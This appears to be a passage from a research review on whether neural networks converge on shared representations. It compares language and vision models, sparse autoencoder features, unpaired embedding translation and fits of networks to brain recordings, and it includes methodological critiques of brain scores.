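The fall to under 6% reflects a severe test, since at τ = 0.01 a 1% difference in length already reduces a link's weight to 0.37. At τ = 1, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer one, so the 85.6% suggests that shared neighbours' distances differ by very roughly 14% on average. Even unrelated networks might come close to that, because distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little. The fading of the trend with model size is more informative. It appeared for language and vision models, and also in pairs of video and language models.

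*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) also finds large differences when comparing how similar two pictures are to a vision model with how similar their captions are to a text model. It reports that the typical discrepancy was about three times as large as between two models of the same kind.

Language models and image classifiers seem to share much of the geometry of words and classes, even though they don't share the geometry of individual pictures and captions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word in a language model the direction of internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and does the same for each class in an image classifier. A single rotation, which preserves distances, mostly maps one model's directions onto the other's after being fitted on some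 of the words.

### Coarse and fine structure

To separate broad categories from finer detail, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They had an AI model write captions of various lengths for the photographs, then compared 12 language models with the vision model DINOv2. They expressed the results as a share of the "ceiling", the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs.

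The language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA, which ranks the distances between all pairs of photographs. Longer captions helped up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference. Language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how each kind of model organises information rather than from details missing from the captions. This is plausible but not certain, since even a 500-word caption omits much of the texture, lighting and layout that may affect a vision model's distances.

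They then looked for the part of the representations that agreed. A network's activity varies more in some directions than in others, so they started with only the directions with the most variance and added more one at a time.

1. With the top three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, its highest value.

2. As they added the remaining directions, it fell to 0.55. Two vision models or two language models lost at most 0.02 in the same test.

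3. The added directions were not just noise. The top three alone reproduced each model's own full ranking of distances with a correlation of only about 0.7, and this rose steadily as more were added.

The other language models behaved nearly the same way, with a peak at three directions in 23 of 24 comparisons. The result also explains why the CKA and RSA scores differed so much. The top three directions account for 80% of the weight in CKA, so disagreement in the rest barely affects it.

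Other studies also find that the shared part is small, but their estimates of its size differ. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) sorted items into clusters and found that the centres of clusters align much better across language and vision than the items within a cluster do. Ten directions captured most of the agreement. Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 directions in their language models to preserve mutual kNN, and agreement collapsed when they compressed much further. Identifying an item's ten nearest neighbours probably takes more detail than roughly ranking all distances.

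Koepke and colleagues also calculated RSA separately among the photographs of each class. The language models reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all photographs together. For the average positions of the classes, RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to what two vision models achieve, then, the order within a class is shared about as well as the arrangement of the classes, which does not fit a simple division into shared categories and unshared details.

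The overall figure is lower because it mostly measures agreement about pairs of photographs from different classes. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, these make up more than 99.9% of all pairs. The models agree fairly well on how dogs in general relate to boats in general, and on which photographs of dogs resemble one another, but less on how a particular photograph of a dog relates to a particular photograph of a boat. The agreement within a class might come from the setting, such as a beach or a sofa, rather than from finer properties of the dog.

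### Which readings are compatible?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what they converge to. Most of the disagreement since 2024 is about what they converge to, and differences in what each group measured explain some of it.

Gröger and colleagues call the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 items local, while Koepke and colleagues call them coarse. Both descriptions are reasonable, because ten items are only about 1% of this set, but the nearest 1% of a million items would be 10,000 items. The claim that networks converge on the same neighbours is therefore well supported for broad neighbourhoods, but it fails between language and vision for very close ones.

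Gröger and colleagues disagree with You and colleagues about whether convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods. The trees from You and colleagues are weak evidence that it does, but the calibrated CKA results are also weak evidence against it. The two groups agree on distances.

Koepke and colleagues challenge the original hypothesis most sharply. If networks were approaching one representation of reality, language and vision models should agree more about which items are close neighbours as the language models improve. In the set of a million items, they did not. Huh and colleagues could answer that captions and pictures contain different information, which they had said would limit similarity. Koepke and colleagues argue that this limit matters in practice, because richer captions stop helping well before language and vision models agree as closely as two vision models do.

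### Which latents could be shared?

Broad categories are the best-supported candidates for latents that language and vision models share. The evidence holds after calibration, with larger sets of items and across several measures. But it supports redundancy rather than mediation, because a picture and its caption also share colours, numbers of objects and settings.

A good predictor is guaranteed to encode a redundant variable only if the variable is redundant over the observables it predicts. Language models do not predict pictures, and DINOv2 is trained without text. If both represent whether something is a dog, this is probably because many parts of a photograph reveal it and so do many parts of a text. The choice of image-caption pairs still limits this evidence, because captions usually name the main object in a picture.

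The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker rather than negative. A car's pose may be redundant over the parts of a photograph, so any good vision network has to encode it, but few texts mention it. The car's exact model may be redundant over the sentences of an article but hard to see in a picture. Each would then be recoverable from one kind of system and perhaps not from the other, which is consistent with the theorem. Low similarity also doesn't rule out a shared latent, as the example of day and night showed.

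## Do networks share individual features, and can one be translated into another?

A similarity score for whole representations can miss a latent that two networks share, so we also have to compare smaller parts of their activity, or transfer information from one network to the other and check what is preserved.

The smallest part of a network to compare is a single neuron. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta Neurons", which Koepke and colleagues summarise as units that represent similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on "universal neurons" in GPT-2 language models. These findings show that some neurons recur across networks, but they don't show that most do. Many neurons also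 respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron is often a poor candidate for a single variable.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds another network's activity from a few active "features". If h is the activity vector, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. The list z is much longer than h. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it might have 16,384 entries for 768 neurons. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, sometimes with a penalty on z. Each feature has a direction, which is the column of W_dec that the autoencoder adds when that feature is active. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing that a person can name.

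An autoencoder's features come in no particular order, so comparing two autoencoders requires matching their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired every feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity of the paired directions. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This standard is demanding, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

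### One network, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, yet the autoencoders shared just 42% of their 32,768 features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

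Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. By contrast, both autoencoders had a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often", with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

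Both autoencoders are applied to the same network, so the differences between their features come from the method. This limits what we can learn by using autoencoders to compare two networks, because the networks may encode the same things even if their features fail to match.

The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoder. Overlap fell when the autoencoder had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. An older design, which penalises the total activity of the features instead of keeping the k largest, was more stable. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the older design reconstructed GPT-2's activity less accurately.

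Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia, partly because they used smaller autoencoders and only required the decoder directions to match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of runs.

Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features activated less often and more often concerned spelling or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, so the stable features probably depend on what the network learned. Scores for automatic descriptions of features could not have shown this, because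 they could be high even for the untrained network.

### Different features can carry the same variable

An unstable feature may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of a network's activity. Suppose a network stores the month as a position on a circle. One autoencoder might have features pointing at January, May and September, while another has features pointing at March, July and November. Either set can rebuild every position on the circle with at most two active features. But each feature is 60° from the nearest features in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so the standard test would find no shared features.

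Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features differ between runs but span nearly the same set of directions. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. Autoencoders reliably recovered 80 features that pointed in varied directions. Another 20 features all lay in one plane, and the features the autoencoders learned for that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network has the same cause.

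In the circle example, the variable to be recovered is the month, not any of the three features. Each autoencoder's features together determine the month, so the two descriptions are the same up to relabelling. Matching features one by one therefore tests for a stronger correspondence than the theorem claims.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which the features must match. They prove that an autoencoder trained on a random sample of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it if:

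1. both have the same design and objective;

2. the data represent the same underlying distribution;

3. training finds the best solution as the data grow;

4. all the best solutions use the same features.

Paulo and Belrose think the mismatch arises because the third condition fails, since training can settle into many different solutions. The circle violates the fourth condition, which better training would not fix. In another example, from the theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), two features always occur together in the data, so no method that only rebuilds the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the GPT-2 experiments, training on ten billion tokens still left about 8% of features unstable.

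Ghosh and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of the features of an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched those of one trained on 500 million, compared with 29% for an autoencoder trained on 50 million. But when the researchers chose a concept in advance and looked for the single feature that best detected it, accuracy was similar at every amount of data. So a labelled human concept can be readable from two sets of features even when most of those features don't match.

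### Comparing features across networks

Features from different networks have directions in different spaces, so we cannot compare them directly. Lan and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by features are similar even across language models. Another approach is to train one set of features for both networks. A crosscoder does this by adding the outputs of two encoders, one for each network, and using the sum to rebuild the activity of both.

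A crosscoder feature may look shared even if its value comes mostly from one network. Dhimoila and colleagues checked for this in image models with a test similar to one for redundancy, giving each encoder only its own network's activity. The score for agreement between corresponding features fell from 0.79 to zero. This drop does not show that the networks lack shared features, because the encoders had not been trained to work alone.

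Dhimoila and colleagues then trained separate autoencoders for the image models and rewarded agreement between them. They distinguished two goals, translation (rebuilding one network's activity from the other's features) and consistency (having corresponding features active on the same inputs).

| What training rewarded, besides reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
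| Nothing further | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, with 1% of inputs paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Information can therefore pass between networks even when their individual features do not correspond. A few paired examples were enough to achieve both goals, so these image models contain features that can be computed from either model alone. Because training searched for such features, the result shows that they exist, but not that they are the networks' main variables.

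### Translation without paired examples

It is easy to fit some map between two networks with enough paired examples and a flexible translator. Translation without pairs is a harder test, because the translator can use only the arrangement of the vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with their method, vec2vec, on text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector.

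1. Embed a million passages with model A and a different million with model B. No passage is in both sets.

2. Build one network that translates A's vectors into B's space and another that translates in the opposite direction. Both pass through a shared intermediate space.

3. Train further networks to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and train the translators to defeat them. The translated vectors then have the same overall distribution as the genuine ones.

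4. Penalise the translators if a vector does not return to its starting point after a round trip, or if translation changes how similar the vectors are to one another.

Without the last step, a translator could satisfy the third step by turning the vector for a passage about football into a realistic vector for a passage about cooking. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the two penalties in the last step for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 0.91 to zero.

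Accuracy was the share of translated vectors whose nearest genuine vector came from the same passage. Three of the models, all built on the network BERT, were so similar that accuracy was at least 0.99 without translation. Therefore, only pairs of models built on different networks can show whether translation works, and for those pairs the untranslated vectors scored zero.

| Test, for models built on different networks | Candidates | Accuracy |
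|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text as in training | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 |
| To or from CLIP, trained on images and text | 8,192 | 0.00–0.72 |

The method also worked between a model with 109 million parameters and one with 4 billion, with an accuracy of about 0.9 among 1,024 candidates. But for unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs with different random starts reached an accuracy of 0.8 within the time allowed. Accuracy was 0.01 with 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million.

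Average cosine similarity does not reveal some of these failures. For one pair of models, it was 0.83 on ordinary text and 0.82 on medical records, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.01. The translated vectors were still in roughly the right region, but they no longer identified the right record.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether specific concepts survived translation by comparing each translated vector with the target model's own vectors for a list of labels. For tweets with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct about as often as with genuine vectors. For medical records, they checked whether the 10 closest of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one. Between models built on different networks, this was true for 9% to 36% of records with translated vectors and 76% to 100% with genuine ones. The method therefore preserves broad topics much better than specific diagnoses,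 at least when the text is unlike its training data.

The failures on ordinary text may come more from the training procedure than from the models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the translator networks with a single linear map that is close to a rotation:

1. Group each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, and match the clusters by how similar they are to one another.

2. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, and use these descriptions to find approximate partners in the other model.

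3. Fit a rotation to the partners, apply it, find better partners, and repeat.

With about 26,000 sentences per model, accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every pair, including the pairs vec2vec had handled worst. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed days on a graphics card. The translations were still inexact. The cosine between translated and genuine vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71 once the average vector was subtracted, though this was enough to pick the right sentence from the candidates.

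Dhimoila and colleagues found that training without pairs failed for their image models, which seems to contradict these results. Their unpaired objectives matched overall distributions or required that translating a vector there and back recover the original, but didn't directly preserve the similarities between vectors. Jha and colleagues' method also failed without a constraint to preserve those similarities, so a method that includes one may work for the image models.

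### What a successful translation establishes

By the theorem, one agent's latent determines another's. A translation that preserves a concept shows that this holds for two particular networks. It also answers the objection, for those networks, that the function relating their latents might be impossible to compute. Almost any two sets of distinct vectors for the same sentences determine each other in principle, so the important finding is that a simple map is enough. A probe trained on one model could then work on the other's translated vectors.

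But successful translation does not establish redundancy. Both models embed the same passage, so they may share a variable that only the whole passage determines. In the earlier noisy-bit example, translating perfectly between the two networks would require at most a change of sign, yet the input they stored was not redundant. To test redundancy by translation, researchers could give one model the first half of each document and the other the second half, then check which concepts still agree.

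The embedding models also had similar purposes and, apart from the one with 4 billion parameters, similar sizes. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. We can therefore learn little from their main results about translating between a text model and an image model.

### Matching images and words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted this harder task with 33 vision models and 27 language models. For each class, such as cats, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures and a language model's vectors over descriptions. Then they looked for the pairing of picture classes with word classes that made the similarities between classes agree best across the two models. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane"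 in both models, that helps to identify all three. Ten classes can be paired in over 3.6 million ways, and checking every pairing soon becomes impossible as classes are added, so they developed a faster approximate method.

They recovered better-than-trivial matches for many sets of classes, but accuracy depended heavily on which classes they used. They also developed a way to select sets that were likely to match well, so we cannot infer from successes on those sets how often an arbitrary set would work. Koepke and colleagues object that such experiments used restricted datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text. Averaging over a class also removes the differences between individual pictures, so the method can only test for broad categories.

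Schnaus and colleagues found that shuffling the correct pairing of classes lowered the similarity between vision and language models. Surprisingly, this also happened with randomly initialised networks. Some of the agreement must therefore already be present in the pictures and texts, perhaps because similar classes share colours in pictures and words in descriptions. We can credit a successful match to what the models learned only after comparing it with results from untrained networks.

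Gupta and colleagues studied models that had learned from images and text together, such as CLIP. After subtracting the averages, they used paired images to fit a rotation from one model's image vectors to another's. The same rotation also aligned the models' text vectors, although they had used no text to fit it. Their theory explains why this can happen.

1. These models score an image x and a text y by the dot product f(x)·g(y). The best possible score is, up to scale and a constant, log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], which measures how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance.

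2. This quantity depends on the data, not on the network. It stays the same up to a constant when two training sets are filtered differently, provided that the filtering of images is independent of the texts and vice versa.

3. If two models give the same dot products for sufficiently varied images and texts, a linear map A must relate their image vectors, by the same kind of argument as for the softmax models.

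4. All the vectors have length 1. If the images are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can preserve all those lengths, and the dot products then force the same map on the texts.

In tests with photographs of pets, the rotation raised the cosine similarity between the two models' image vectors from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. About 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the rotation, and it also worked on another dataset without refitting. More flexible maps fitted the images better but transferred worse to text, so flexibility alone does not explain the rotation's success on text.

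This is good evidence that the models share a stable relation between images and text. But all of them learned from paired images and captions, and Gupta and colleagues mainly tested whether the vectors still identified the right class on small classification datasets. They did not establish that the method can find one specific image or text among many. As with the softmax models, the theory doesn't require a natural latent.

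### When stitching works but representations differ

Stitching, which joins two networks through a small trained layer, also carries information from one to the other. According to Koepke and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2023 Merullo and colleagues connected image networks to language models with a learned linear map, without changing either.

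A stitched network can work even if its parts track different things. In a set of handwritten digits where each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour, one network could learn to recognise the colours and another the shapes. If the 3s are red, a linear layer could map the first network's response to red onto the second network's representation of the shape of a 3. With every colour mapped this way, the stitched network would label every image correctly. Both networks encode the digit's identity, which can be recovered from either colour or shape, but neither needs to encode the other's concept. Given a red 7, the stitched network would answer 3, while the second network alone would answer 7.

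Smith and colleagues (2025) found that stitched networks can work even when their representations differ. Kumar and colleagues (2025) described networks with the same outputs but disordered internal structure. Koepke and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that matching behaviour does not imply shared structure. If two networks already perform the same task well, successful stitching may show only that both encode the answer. Stitching is more informative when the receiving network needs a variable that the other was never trained to output.

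## Do networks converge with human brains and human concepts?

The networks compared so far have similar parts and training methods, which may explain some of their agreement. A human brain is a more independent comparison. Its cells communicate in electrical pulses, evolution shaped its wiring, and it learns from years of looking, moving and talking. If a brain and a network still represent the same pictures or sentences similarly, shared hardware and training methods are less likely to be the reason. The comparison is only partly independent, though, because most networks learn from text and photographs that people made.

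Comparing networks with brains also matters for alignment. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review posted on LessWrong, connects this comparison to ontology identification, the problem of finding human concepts inside an AI system.

### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Researchers present the same stimuli to people and to a network. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but lags behind it by seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) use sensors outside the skull to detect the brain's electrical and magnetic signals, respectively. They follow activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it only roughly.

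Most studies then fit a regression called an encoding model. If X is the table of network activity, with one row per stimulus, and Y is the table of brain activity in the same order, the regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, because a network with thousands of neurons could otherwise fit the noise in the recordings. Researchers use the fitted weights to predict brain activity for held-out stimuli. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is a common "brain score". RSA needs no fitted weights, since it only correlates the network's list of pairwise distances with the brain's.

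Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with noisy recordings. Suppose a person sees the same pictures twice, and the two recordings from one voxel correlate at 0.25. If the noise is independent, a perfect model of the repeatable response would correlate with either recording at √0.25, or 0.5. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a model with a raw correlation of 0.3 would reach 60% of it.

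### Training, size and type of image

Many earlier studies compared finished networks that differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. They compared these with fMRI recordings of eight people, who each viewed about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, and with MEG recordings of four people viewing 22,500 pictures of objects. They calculated three scores:

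1. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity. They divided the pictures into five parts and predicted the responses to each part from a regression fitted on the other four.

2. The spatial score tests whether the network's layers follow the order of the brain's regions. For each region, they found the layer that predicted it best, then correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

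3. The temporal score tests the order in time. They found when each layer best predicted the MEG signal, then correlated that time with the layer's depth.

In the largest model (7 billion parameters), the average encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, and the best voxel reached 0.45. These are raw correlations, so they don't show how close the model came to the noise ceiling. The spatial score reached about 0.4. The temporal score was 0.96 in the paper's text but 0.84 in a figure caption. The spatial and temporal scores were both negative before training, so a network doesn't match the brain's order just by having layers.

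The encoding score reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Regions further from V1 took longer (correlation of 0.91), and the slower regions were also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Raugel and colleagues therefore suggest that training might model how vision develops. However, all their recordings came from adults, so they could not observe development directly.

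Model size had a smaller effect. Among four models trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the encoding score rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. Larger models also have wider layers, which give the regression more predictors. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09, lower than all four, so either the rise stops or the averages are not comparable.

To test the effect of data, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three came to match the brain better as they trained, but the one trained on photographs scored highest on all three measures. People don't grow up seeing microscope images of cells, so part of the match must come from properties that very different images share, while the rest depends on training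 on the sort of scenes that people see.

### Pictures in the brain, captions in the model

As when comparing two networks, we learn more by giving the person a photograph and the network only its caption than by showing both the same photograph.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, used the same fMRI recordings of eight people. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and used RSA to compare each region across people, and then with 37 vision and language models. They recorded each model's best-matching layer.

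The vision models matched the brain in almost the same regions where people's brains matched one another. Across regions, similarity between people predicted similarity to vision models with an R² of 0.94. Some of this relationship reflects recording quality, because regions with a more reliable signal also showed more similarity between people.

The language models mainly matched one area on the side of the brain, towards the back, that responds to bodies, movement and social content. They matched this area better than the vision models did. In early visual areas, and in regions on the underside of the brain that represent the layout of scenes, the language models' similarity to the brain was near zero or negative.

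This pattern suggests that a picture and its caption both carry information about people, animals and what they are doing. The shared information may be coarse. A language model's similarity in its first layer, before it has combined the words much, strongly predicted its similarity in later layers (a correlation of 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla compare this to a "bag of concepts", in which the things a caption mentions matter but the way the sentence relates them hardly does.

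Perhaps only models trained to predict the next word fail to match the other regions. Other studies found that language models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors do match them. So the training objective, as well as the information in the caption, can affect whether a model's representation of the caption resembles the brain's.

### Do better models match brains better?

If capable networks and brains both approach the same model of the world, brain scores should rise as language models improve. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 with this prediction in mind. Twenty-two used encoding models. They concluded that the evidence generally supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, though not uniformly.

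Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that prediction accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. Models trained on both text and images usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on only one of them. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 language models with brain recordings of people listening to natural speech, and found higher correlations for models that were better at a sentence-understanding task.

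Other results in the review are harder to reconcile with the prediction. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and counted only the improvement from training, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve the match. Middle layers also usually match the brain better than the last layers, which are closest to the model's output.

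This evidence seems mixed on whether larger and more capable models match brains better, though López-Cardona and colleagues count it as support for that hypothesis. Training on language appears to improve the match, but the benefit may level off long before the models stop improving. Lin and colleagues' result also means that the better match in larger models may largely be an effect of width.

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared the representations that 14 networks trained on EEG recordings produced for recordings of six people watching three hours of a television comedy. They scored each network by how well its representations predicted standard features of the EEG signal, such as the power in different frequency bands. Within each family of networks, those with better scores were more similar to networks from other families, by both mutual kNN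 and CKA. The number of parameters did not consistently predict similarity.

This is convergence between models of brain recordings, not between brains and models of the world. Some of it may also be built into the test, since two representations that contain the same features of the signal will tend to resemble each other. Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG networks with vision and language models that received the same scenes. The better EEG networks had higher CKA with language models, but there was no consistent trend for mutual kNN.

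Waehner and colleagues calibrated their scores by shifting one whole recording in time against the other instead of shuffling single moments, because neighbouring moments of a recording are not interchangeable. For one family of EEG networks, raw mutual kNN with a vision model rose with size, but the chance level rose about as fast.

### What else can produce a high brain score?

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) did much to popularise the comparison of language models with brains. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, appeared to explain all of the explainable variance in one set. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found two problems.

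The first problem was how earlier studies chose their held-out sentences. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers pick test sentences at random, most have neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. These contained no information about language, yet they outperformed GPT2-XL. When the test set consisted of whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

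The second problem remained even with whole passages held out. Simple features of the sentences could account for most of what GPT2-XL explained, as the table shows for the two experiments in the main dataset.

| Features in the regression | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The above and a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
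| The above, word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% to 100% of the score. This removes the apparent evidence that the architecture resembles the brain even before training. In a second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's score. In the third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

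Some later work limits this criticism. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Merlin and Toneva found that language models still predicted activity in language regions even when they controlled for information about individual words and for the models' accuracy at predicting the next word. Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match between models and brains. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recording per person, where complex features might add much more.

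The result is a serious problem for the claim that brains and language models process sentences by the same mechanism. It is less damaging to the claim that they share concepts. For that claim, the vectors for individual words matter most, because they carry word meanings. Adding them raised the explained share by 42 percentage points in one experiment and 29 in the other. That gain is compatible with brains and networks sharing many concepts that single words express. The part of the score that comes from sentence length and position is not evidence for shared concepts.

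Schaeffer et al. (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, argue more generally that researchers who search for the highest regression score mostly rediscover which representations suit linear regression. They describe a case in which the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the brain circuit they were supposed to explain. Suppose a voxel responds to a picture's overall brightness. A wide network probably carries brightness in some combination of its neurons, whether or not later layers use it, and the regression can find that combination.

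Experiments that change the stimuli or the brain's response also suggest that accurate prediction of brain activity is weak evidence that a network resembles the brain. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) tested networks on recordings from macaques that saw objects against different backgrounds. The background should matter little if a score reflects object recognition, and the paper concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks which accurately predict the responses of visual neurons vary greatly in how well researchers can use them to design images that control those neurons.

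The objection is weaker against comparisons that hold the regression fixed. In the DINOv3 study, the 7-billion-parameter network had the same width before and after training, so width alone cannot explain why its score tripled. Studies using RSA, which fits no weights, also found matches. Chen and Bonner (2024) reversed the usual regression by predicting dimensions of vision networks from brain activity. The dimensions that brain activity predicted best tended to be those that many networks shared. This is closer to the evidence required to argue from convergence, although broad, strong dimensions may be easier to predict from any source.

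A network's match to the brain is harder to judge for language than for vision. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that neuroscientists already knew the order of the main visual areas, so they could check whether a network's layers followed it. They have no comparable map of the stages of language processing, so they have no agreed standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

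### Odd-one-out judgements

We can also compare concepts through people's choices. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

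Researchers have 4.7 million such judgements from people about 1,854 objects. To summarise them, they give each object a list of weights, x, and fit the weights so that the probability of pairing objects i and j, with k as the odd one out, is

exp(xi·xj) / (exp(xi·xj) + exp(xi·xk) + exp(xj·xk))

Rotating all the lists would leave every probability unchanged, so the choices alone do not determine the dimensions. The method therefore requires the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, which tends to produce dimensions that people can name, such as "food-related" or "red".

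In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two older models. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers, compared these with 66 human dimensions, and tested how well each set matched fMRI recordings.

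| Comparison | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Match with the brain by RSA, relative to the human dimensions | about 60% | about 85% |
| Match with the brain by regression, relative to the human dimensions | about 90% | nearly 100% |

All three sets had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and technology, but only the human set had dimensions for colours such as red and white. ChatGPT-3.5 never saw the pictures, so it could hardly have used the colours of the objects in them, and Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions brought its choices closer to people's. Both models also looked more human under the regression than under RSA, as we would expect if flexible fitting hides differences.

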